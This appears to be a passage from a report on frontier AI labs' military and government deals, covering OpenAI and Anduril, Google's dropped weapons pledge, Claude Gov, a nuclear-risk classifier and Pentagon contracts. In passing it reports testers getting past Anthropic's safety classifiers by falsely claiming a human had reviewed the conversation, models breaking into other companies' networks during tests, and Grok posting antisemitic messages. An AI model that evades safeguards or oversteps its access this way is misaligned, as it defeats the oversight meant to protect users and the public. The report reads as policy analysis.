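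The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable given the wording of Anduril's announcement. The company wrote that troops faced threats from "both emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms" (older aircraft with pilots), and described the project as a defense against drones "and other aerial devices". Software that can identify a hostile drone from radar and camera data would need little change to identify a hostile helicopter.

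Executives quickly replied that the work was limited to defensive systems meant to save American lives, and a spokesperson said OpenAI's policy team had vetted it. The executives also argued that militaries that answer to elected governments should have the best technology available, because authoritarian governments would not hold back from using AI for war. They added that military projects could teach the US government about AI and help it prepare for an adversary's use of it. Some employees countered that the United States sells weapons to authoritarian allies. Others supported the deal and said they were thankful that the company allowed the discussion.

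Management gave a reasonable argument for helping to defend soldiers, but a weaker account of what would keep OpenAI's help defensive. In the reported messages, executives stated that limit but did not explain how OpenAI would detect or stop a breach once Anduril had built a model into Lattice. The two companies' joint announcement promised "robust oversight" and protocols emphasizing trust and accountability, but gave no details of either. The worry was more concrete because Anduril was also developing autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* noted.

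The race between states was a more prominent justification for the OpenAI-Anduril deal than for the other deals in these months. The announcement described an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warned that America might lose the technological edge behind its security. Anduril wrote more bluntly on X that "America needs to win", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Altman's statement was milder. He said OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make sure AI upholds democratic values, and he did not name China.

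OpenAI still put its name to the joint text, so it shares responsibility for the argument. It had explained its January policy change by citing clarity and a cybersecurity project. Eleven months later it was helping to justify a defense contract by citing the danger of falling behind China. This is evidence that OpenAI had come to use the race as a reason, but not that it had made racing a priority, because the employees in the reported messages doubted that the limit would hold and didn't claim that OpenAI had dropped a test or a limit to move faster.

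### Google deletes its pledge

Google had more to retract than the others because its 2018 pledge was a public response to its own employees. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) cites an archived copy showing that the pledge was still online on January 30, 2025. On February 4, Google replaced its principles with a version that omitted the list headed "AI applications we will not pursue."

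The old list had four entries. Google's *AI Principles*, the new text, keeps something of two of them.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | Google will not build technology likely to cause overall harm. If there is a material risk, it will go ahead only where benefits substantially outweigh risks. | Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. |
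| Weapons | Google will not build weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not build technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles. | Google will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with widely accepted principles. |

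Google's general test for harm barely changed, because it had always involved weighing benefits against risks. Google replaced its refusal to build technology that violates international law with an aim to follow that law, and it removed the other two entries. A Google manager asked to build a targeting system could have refused in 2024 by citing a line in the principles, but in 2025 would have to argue that the harm outweighed the benefit. A general who thinks the system will win a war can always claim a very large benefit.

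Losing the weapons pledge mattered more than losing the surveillance pledge. When Google published them in 2018, Peter Asaro, a media scholar who was campaigning against autonomous weapons, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but said the surveillance pledge left too much wiggle room, asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" (Stanford CIS, *Google just released a set of ethical principles*).

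Google kept some restraints. Its product policies and terms of use still ruled out illegal activity, among other things. Much as it had promised in 2018, it said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. On that basis, a standard office assistant for the Air Force would presumably be approved more easily than a purpose-built weapon. DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had also signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Google did not mention that pledge in the announcement.

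Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into something as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

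In 2018 an AI contract usually meant building a particular tool, such as the software that labeled trucks in Maven's drone video, and a company could decide not to build it. By 2025 Google sold one general model that could draft a letter or help plan an air raid, and a ban on building certain applications is a poor fit for such a product. If all the companies in democracies refused military work, their countries' armies might also end up with worse AI than unaccountable armies have.

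The argument might justify helping a democracy's army with weapons, but it does not explain why a company guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" needed to withdraw a promise about surveillance that violates international norms. If democracies should lead because they respect such norms, Google would have given up little by keeping the promise. Hassabis and Manyika did not address this, or even say that the two promises were gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Google did leave the 2018 text on its blog, under a note about the update, so readers could compare the versions.

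Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had acted without consulting its employees. In the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), she said staff had long felt that Google "should not be in the business of war". In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, some 5% of its staff, had signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Staff protest had ended Google's Maven contract in 2018, but the company kept its new principles in 2025.

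No Tech for Apartheid, a group of tech workers who campaign against Google's military contracts, attributed the change to money. In *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), the group linked it to Google's retreat from its diversity programs the same week. According to the group, Google's personnel chief, Fiona Cicconi, told staff that the company was ending those programs to protect its government contracts from "risk". If so, executives were thinking about federal customers when they published the new principles. But Cicconi was talking about diversity programs, and Google could have wanted Pentagon money while also believing that democracies should lead in AI.

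In a February 19 letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, senators complained that the new text lacked guidelines on which technologies Google would or would not develop (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They asked him to explain the company's plans in writing.

### Did the labs copy one another?

Anthropic's announcement came three days after Meta's. OpenAI and Anduril followed 27 days later, and Google 62 days after that, so the sequence took 92 days.

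The shortest interval, the three days between Meta's announcement on November 4 and Anthropic's, is the weakest evidence of copying. Claude was already running in Palantir's accredited environment when Anthropic announced the deal, and three companies could not have negotiated a partnership and installed a model on a Secret-level system in three days. Meta had also been working with its partners before November 4. Anthropic and Meta must have prepared their moves in parallel, though either could have chosen its announcement date with the other in mind.

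OpenAI had a month to react to the November deals, but it was looking for defense work before Meta or Anthropic announced anything. Fortune (2024) reported in October that OpenAI had hired Palantir's chief information security officer. At most, the November deals made OpenAI move faster or made defense work easier to justify to its staff.

Google is the lab most likely to have imitated the others. It had time to watch the other three, and by February 2025 it could truthfully tell employees that every major competitor served the military. But Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, with Pichai at the inauguration, and the new administration explains the timing at least as well. The labs also had other prompts in common. Biden's memorandum telling agencies to adopt frontier AI came out eleven days before Meta's announcement, and the presidential election took place between Meta's announcement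 and Anthropic's.

The labs also shared some partners. Palantir was on Meta's list, hosted Claude, and was working with Microsoft to offer GPT-4. Anduril was on Meta's list and then signed with OpenAI, and Amazon worked with both Meta and Anthropic. Contractors like these had good reason to line up several models at once, to offer customers a choice and avoid depending on one supplier. Their efforts to do so could have produced the same cluster of dates even if the labs had ignored one another. Those efforts would also have put pressure on the labs, because a lab that turned Palantir down would have known that Palantir could offer its customers another lab's model.

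## January to August 2025: model versions made only for government

Until early 2025, the labs had mostly changed what governments could do with ordinary models. During 2025 they also began to offer models or services adapted for government customers and available only to them. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January, Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June, and xAI announced Grok for Government in July.

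A government version can differ from the public product in where it runs, how the lab trained it to behave, and which usage terms the customer accepts. When an agency runs an ordinary model on its own secure servers, the lab may no longer see the questions, but the model still refuses the same requests as the public version. A retrained model may answer questions that the public version refuses, regardless of where it runs. New usage terms change only what the customer has agreed to do or not do with the model.

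Despite the similar names, the main products differ a lot on these points.

| Version | Where it runs | Training | Usage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | An agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | Standard GPT-4o | OpenAI's ordinary policies |
| OpenAI models at Los Alamos | A supercomputer on a classified network | Standard o3, as far as OpenAI announced | OpenAI reviews proposed nuclear security uses |
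| Claude Gov | Classified networks, through partner companies | Customized to refuse less | Looser than the public policy, with some bans kept |
| Gemini on isolated systems | Servers running Google's cloud software, cut off from the internet | Standard Gemini, as far as Google announced | Google's general terms include its public use policy, but classified contracts may differ |

### Ordinary models in secure places

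ChatGPT Gov was the smallest change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency installs it in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, which makes it easier to meet the rules for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff got GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and much the same features as business customers. OpenAI was still evaluating whether to move it to Microsoft's classified systems. More than 90,000 people in federal, state and local government had already used ChatGPT since 2024, so the new version mostly made existing use more secure.

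Two days later, on January 30, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. Most of the uses listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. The company also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security work, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

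By August, Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the plan "was always to move the machine to a secure network", and listed studying aging plutonium among its new tasks. Plutonium forms the core of nuclear warheads, and the laboratories study how it ages largely to judge whether old warheads still work. This is weapons maintenance, which OpenAI's ban on developing weapons may or may not cover. OpenAI did not say in its January announcement what sort of project would fail its review.

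Anthropic was working with the same laboratories. In July 2025 the company said that Lawrence Livermore would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff, for research that included nuclear deterrence.

Google offered its Gemini models to customers who cannot connect to the internet through its "air-gapped" cloud, which runs Google's software on servers cut off from outside networks. In April 2025, Google said that the US government had approved the system for Secret and Top Secret work and that Gemini was available on it (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The Pentagon gave its own IL6 approval in May (Palmer, 2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*).

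Only the installations, not the underlying products, are exclusive to government. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that when Google put Gemini on general sale for isolated systems in August, the early customers included Singaporean agencies and a Japanese phone company. An approval also does not show that anyone used the model. In March 2026 Anthropic was still citing a press report that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

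Google's general terms for the isolated cloud require customers to follow its public list of prohibited uses. A 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* also covers customers who weaken or switch off the safety filters, where the service permits it, and makes them solely responsible for what the model then produces. A government could get a more permissive Gemini this way without Google retraining it.

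### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Anthropic went further by changing the model itself. It announced Claude Gov on June 5, 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), although the Pentagon had been using it through Anthropic's partners since March. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had the models, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in Top Secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Claude for Government is a separate product that state agencies and government contractors can also buy.

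Anthropic said it had built the models using feedback from its government customers, for work such as intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and "operational support". The models were meant to better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to national security, and complex cybersecurity data. They would also "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

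When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, it described a broader change than its 2025 announcement, which seemed to concern only the handling of classified material. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, such as those involving classified documents, "military operations, or threat analysis." Anthropic had a reason to stress its flexibility in court, because the Pentagon was accusing it of obstruction, but anyone who had read only the 2025 announcement would still have underestimated the change.

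Some refusals that make sense for the public get in an analyst's way. Suppose soldiers capture a document in which a militia's engineer explains how to build a roadside bomb that defeats a particular jammer. The army classifies it Secret, and an analyst asks a model to translate it and list the parts so that her colleagues can trace the suppliers. A public model can't verify who she is, and her request looks like a stranger asking for a bomb's parts list from a leaked document, so it should probably refuse. On a classified network, her agency has already vetted her and she already has the instructions, so a refusal protects nobody and delays the search for the suppliers.

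Government staff have also had this problem outside intelligence work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. There is good reason to make a public model cautious with questions about dangerous diseases, but the agency's work involves such questions. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's needs.

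Vetting establishes only that a user may see classified information, not that her office's requests are lawful. If her superiors asked for a list of Americans who had attended a protest, a secure network would not protect the people listed, but a model's refusal might. A lab that reduces refusals for government users therefore has to distinguish refusals meant to prevent misuse by strangers from those meant to prevent misuse by the government. Anthropic has not explained in its public descriptions of Claude Gov how it did this.

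The announcement mentions no foreign or domestic competitor. But in February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had been first on classified networks, at the national laboratories and with custom models for national security (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Being first mattered to the company, at least as a selling point. That doesn't show that it raced, since Anthropic said Claude Gov had the same safety testing as its other models, and there is no sign that it cut a test short. The documented pressure came from customers who wanted fewer refusals.

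### The limits that remained

The best evidence about Claude Gov's limits comes from the lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) set out facts that neither side disputed. Many of them rest on statements by Anthropic's own staff, but the Pentagon did not contest them even though it was trying hard to show that Anthropic was dangerous.

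Commercial versions of Claude have three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The second layer is much weaker in Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The third layer is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

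The written terms were also looser than Anthropic's public pages suggested. Its help page gave one example of an exception, foreign intelligence analysis, and still banned malicious cyber operations. The District Court found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may have reasoned that a lawful attack on an enemy's network isn't "malicious", but few readers of the help page would have guessed that such attacks were allowed. The court's order doesn't give the date when Anthropic added these permissions, so they may not have applied when Claude Gov launched.

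Throughout, the Pentagon's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic describes as warfare without human oversight.

Anthropic had limited its exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2. That limit also began to matter when the company placed its most capable public model, Claude Opus 4, at Level 3, two weeks before it announced Claude Gov. Anthropic did not say in the announcement which model Claude Gov was based on or what level it had assigned the model, so readers could not tell whether the company was keeping to its limit.

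### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic gained access to government expertise by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 the agency's specialists began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave, to find out whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. They worked in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose what they found.

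After a year of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program meant to identify conversations in which people seek help with nuclear weapons without flagging students, doctors or people arguing about energy policy. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic, which turned the list into software.

Neither side could give the other real examples to test the classifier on, because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process. Anthropic used more than 300 such prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning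 AI talk*.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, and that 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

The absence of false alarms is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. All its errors, 3.8% of all test prompts, were concerning prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so these made up about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With a little luck, a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none of those 80.

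This matters because nearly everyone who talks to Claude is harmless. If 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching about 95 real cases.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations, flagging discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as being about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's report gave no error rates for real conversations.

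Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted the classifier's value, arguing that it had little to protect if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Her objection is strong if the danger is that Claude will leak a secret, but weaker if the danger is that it will help someone assemble published physics and engineering into a working plan.

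### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about ChatGPT Gov and the Los Alamos deployment from public information. OpenAI has published safety evaluations of GPT-4o and o3, and anyone could try the public versions. The results should mostly apply if the government received the same models, but outsiders can learn little from them about how a model behaves when scientists connect it to secret data and laboratory software.

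Evaluations of the public Claude are a poor guide to Claude Gov, because Anthropic changed the behavior that many of them measure. The company said the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but its announcement gave no results. Even the same tests might need a different passing mark, since explaining a bomb-maker's notes is a failure for a public model but may be part of Claude Gov's job.

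The government tests each new version before using it. According to the District Court, cloud providers and the Pentagon give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the process. This is a useful check on whether the model is reliable and secure, but it is less likely to catch a model that helps too readily with something the Pentagon should not be doing, because the Pentagon is also the customer.

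Once Claude Gov is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, just as it could not in the first Palantir deployment. It also cannot change the model or shut it down, only train a replacement. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, its 2024 announcement of the first exceptions, Anthropic had committed to "regularly evaluating our partnerships and their impacts", which is hard to do under those conditions.

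Monitoring is still technically possible. Claude Gov produces risk scores, and Google's isolated cloud gives customers audit logs. An inspector with the right clearance could use these records to look for abuse if the agency keeps them and gives the inspector access.

### Do these versions make government AI less safe?

Critics can point out that Anthropic weakened the safeguards that did not depend on the customer's honesty. The public Claude may refuse a bad request, and if it doesn't, other software may intervene or alert the company. Claude Gov refuses less, and the software cannot intervene or alert Anthropic, so Anthropic relies more on a contract with an organization that can classify the evidence of a breach. Customers may also keep asking for fewer refusals. The disputed Pentagon draft that called for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI suggests that some officials wanted as few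 as possible.

Anthropic can reply that agencies were going to use AI anyway. An analyst whose approved model keeps refusing requests may switch to a worse option, such as a downloaded model with no refusals or contractual limits. A model that handles regional dialects and intelligence reports well should also make fewer mistakes, and in this work a mistranslated sentence can lead to an attack on the wrong house. Anthropic kept its bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans, and it later gave up a good deal of government business to defend them.

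Supporters also argue that working closely with government teaches the labs about dangers they could not study alone. The NNSA project is one example. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes another. American and British government testers found that they could get past the company's classifiers by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the conversation, and Anthropic fixed the flaw.

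These are good reasons to let government experts test models, but a lab can do that without selling a version that refuses less. The NNSA began its tests with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model anyone could use, eleven months before the Pentagon started using Claude Gov. The case for Claude Gov therefore depends on whether it is a better tool for analysts than the alternatives. That is plausible, but the public has almost no evidence about how it behaves.

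Anthropic could publish some figures without giving away secrets, such as how often Claude Gov refuses to help compile files on American protesters and how that compares with the public Claude. The company and the NNSA had already published accuracy figures for the nuclear classifier, which deals with one of the most secret subjects there is.

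## June and July 2025: the Pentagon's contracts with four labs

Until June 2025, the frontier labs had reached military users mostly through other companies, such as Palantir and Microsoft. That month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began contracting with them directly. It signed OpenAI first and added Anthropic, Google and xAI four weeks later, on nearly identical terms.

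### OpenAI's award

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a program that brought its existing public-sector work under one name. That work included ChatGPT Gov, deployments at the national laboratories, and projects with NASA, the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the Air Force Research Laboratory. OpenAI also offered agencies custom national security models "on a limited basis" and an early view of what it was building so they could plan ahead.

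The program's first new partner was the CDAO, under a contract with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI (2025) presented the contract as help with "administrative operations", and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and cyber defense. The Pentagon's regular list of new awards that day, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (U.S. Department of War, 2025), instead described the work as building prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains".

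Both descriptions can be true, since a pilot could start with hospital paperwork under an agreement that permits much more. But anyone who read only OpenAI's post would not have known that the agreement covered warfighting. The CDAO did little to clear this up. One of its officials told DefenseScoop that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges", while Breaking Defense (2025) understood the agents as something like personal assistants for mundane tasks.

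An agent carries out steps by itself, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* used the example of planning a vacation, where a chatbot suggests hotels and an agent books one with your credit card. In a supply office, a chatbot would draft a request for spare parts and an agent would submit it. Mistakes matter more with agents because the parts may ship before anyone reads the request.

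OpenAI said every use had to comply with its usage policies, but it had already interpreted the weapons ban in those policies loosely enough to work with Anduril on drone defense.

### Technology executives join the Army Reserve

On June 13, three days before OpenAI's award, the Army swore in the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, as a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. He joined Detachment 201, a new unit of part-time senior advisers. The other three members were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Meta's chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) tied the unit to the Army's plan for a force that is "leaner, smarter, and more lethal".

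Weil's commission probably did not win OpenAI the contract, despite the suspicious timing. The Army ran the detachment, while the CDAO, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, awarded the contract. Planning for the awards had also begun under Biden.

The better objection is that these officers advise the military while their employers sell to it. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials and analysts who raised such ethical concerns, though some were also excited by the idea. The Army replied that the advisers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. The advisers also file confidential financial disclosures, lawyers review each task, and the law bars the advisers from choosing vendors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that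 Sankar could not be involved in AI programs in his reserve role and had helped manage talent.

These rules cover purchases better than they cover the advice that leads to purchases. The Army said the first four advisers had influenced its work on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but it did not say who had advised on what. An executive who persuades a general that every brigade needs AI agents enlarges the market in which his employer competes, even if he does not choose the vendor. Lawyers in the legal review might catch this if they interpret "financial interests" broadly.

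Asked why the executives could not advise as civilians, Miller said that they wanted to serve in uniform, and that units see a difference when the person helping them wears one. That is probably true, but it is also a reason for care, because it is harder for a captain to ignore a lieutenant colonel than a salesman. In June 2026 the Army commissioned three more executives, none of them employed by a frontier lab.

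### The terms and the money

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with the one OpenAI had received in June. Doug Matty, who ran the office, said adopting AI was helping the department "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". He expected to use the companies' products in warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each of the three as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" with a value of $200 million. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, the same amount it had obligated to OpenAI a month earlier. Across the four contracts, it committed about $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling of $800 million. To pay out the rest, the CDAO would have to exercise its options, which Breaking Defense noted "isn't guaranteed".

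The third notice names AIQ Phase LLC, in San Francisco, as the recipient, with the same terms and the next contract number after Anthropic's. xAI apparently took the award through this legal entity, so a search of that day's notices for "xAI" finds nothing.

Sources differ on how long the contracts were to run. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's database of federal contracts lists its dates as July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027 (*HQ08832590014*). But the Pentagon estimated in its notices that all four companies would finish in July 2026. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, and the Pentagon later extended it by a year. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had also raised the sum committed under the agreement by one dollar.

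A lab might want such a small contract because it can lead to a production contract. When a company completes a prototype that it won in a competition, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without holding another competition. For example, the June 16 list includes an award to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, under the exception for follow-ons to prototypes. The firm received up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. HigherGov lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards as competed, so both labs could later receive production contracts in the same way.

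The contract type also affects who decides on limits to how the military uses a model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that ordinary federal contracts come with standard terms, while Pentagon officials tailor the terms of these agreements to each deal. A lab could therefore ask for such a limit, and the Pentagon could ask the lab to drop it, with no standard clause to settle the matter.

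### What the Pentagon bought

Official announcements in 2025 gave few details about the work. In September 2026, The Intercept reported more, based on contract papers it had obtained through its lawsuit. All four labs had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. Possible uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

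The agreements also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the labs data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would provide access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and tell the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified settings.

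Engineers and policy experts from each lab would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which people act out their decisions in an imagined crisis. In an exercise about a cyberattack on a port, the officials might say what they would ask the AI to do, and the engineers might tell them which of those tasks the model would get wrong. The officials could learn a lot this way, with less at stake than in a real attack. The engineers would also learn what the military most wants from the next version.

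The Pentagon hoped the contracts would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In most earlier deals, a lab had supplied a model and another company had fitted it to the customer's work. Under the 2025 agreements, the labs' own staff would learn about military problems and adapt their models to them, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Gov.

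Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The papers show close collaboration, but none of the passages that The Intercept quotes from the original agreements mentions targeting or killing. The term "warfighting" can include both, as well as logistics such as moving fuel.

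Goodfriend also pointed out that the labs kept citing their red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts mentioning "autonomous systems". A lab could consistently help with autonomous systems that aren't weapons, such as a self-steering supply boat, while refusing to help with autonomous weapons. But the contracts' wording could cover both. The quoted passages don't limit what the Pentagon may do with the prototypes, although the text the government blacked out may do so.

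Later versions of the contracts added to what the Pentagon was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions of the additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore tell what kind of help the Pentagon wanted in July 2025, but not which projects it added later.

The dispute over whether the "minimal refusal rates" document, a 2026 amendment, was a draft casts some doubt on the other documents The Intercept received. However, The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. The July 2025 language is better supported because much of it appears in all four companies' agreements, and the labs did not dispute it when The Intercept asked for comment.

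### Forecasting the labs' own risks

The labs also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant predicting the dangers their own future models might pose. In the contracts, the Pentagon credited frontier labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what the technology would do next. It wanted their forecasts "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

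Strategic surprise occurs when an adversary has a capability that you had not prepared for. Avoiding it differs somewhat from being careful with your own technology. If Anthropic predicted that its next model would be able to find hidden flaws in the software that runs power stations, the Pentagon could respond in several ways. It could act defensively and fix the software at its own bases before an enemy got a similar model. It could put speed first, ordering the new model early and using it against an enemy's power stations. Or it could be cautious and keep the model off its own networks until someone had tested it. A briefing on Anthropic's prediction would support any of these responses.

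The forecasting clause serves both speed and caution, because a forecast of dangerous abilities can contain much the same information as a product preview. But the contracts make it easier to act on a forecast by speeding up than by slowing down. They were meant to get frontier AI into use faster, and the passages The Intercept quotes don't require anyone to delay anything because of a forecast of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's June announcement also promoted "insight into what's coming next" as a benefit for government customers, who could use it to find new applications.

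Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, doubted that the forecasts were worth much. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far contained little evidence and favored risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. A lab that warns of an arms race gives its customer a reason to buy. Khlaaf also questioned whether the labs were fit to design safeguards, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. She wanted independent experts to judge the risks, because a company that reports on its own products has a conflict of interest.

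Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest. Her remedy works well for existing models but less well for forecasts, because often only the lab knows what its next model can do. An outside expert can't test a model that is still in training unless the lab allows it. The break-ins show that the labs are bad at containing their models, but also why a military customer would want early warning of what a new model might do.

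The Pentagon could reduce the problem by recording each lab's predictions and comparing them with the models that came out. Within a year or so, it would learn which labs exaggerate and which miss things. This would make the forecasts more useful and give labs a reason to be accurate. Whether the Pentagon did this is not public.

The Pentagon's agreement with xAI praised the company's forecasting skill just as it had praised the other labs', although xAI had just failed to foresee the effects of its own update. This is one reason to doubt the Pentagon's confidence in the labs' ability to forecast.

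### xAI and the question of vetting

After xAI updated Grok on July 7, 2025, the chatbot began to post antisemitic messages, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors* reported that the company apologized. xAI had a Pentagon contract within days of the apology.

On the day of the award, xAI announced Grok for Government, a set of products for federal, state, local and national security customers that included its latest model, Grok 4. According to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, the company planned to offer custom models for national security and "critical science", some of them for classified settings, and engineers with security clearances to support them. Agencies could also now buy xAI's products through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases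 for the whole government. CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract* described the agreement as making it possible to use Grok across the federal government.

Officials said little about whether anyone had checked Grok before the awards. In its announcement, the CDAO called the companies leaders in frontier AI and praised their work on its risks, but it did not mention the posts or any test that a model had to pass before an award. The Pentagon told Mathews that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the others. The GSA said that it welcomed "all American companies and models who abide by our terms and conditions". The CDAO may have tested all four labs' models thoroughly, but it has given the public no evidence that it did.

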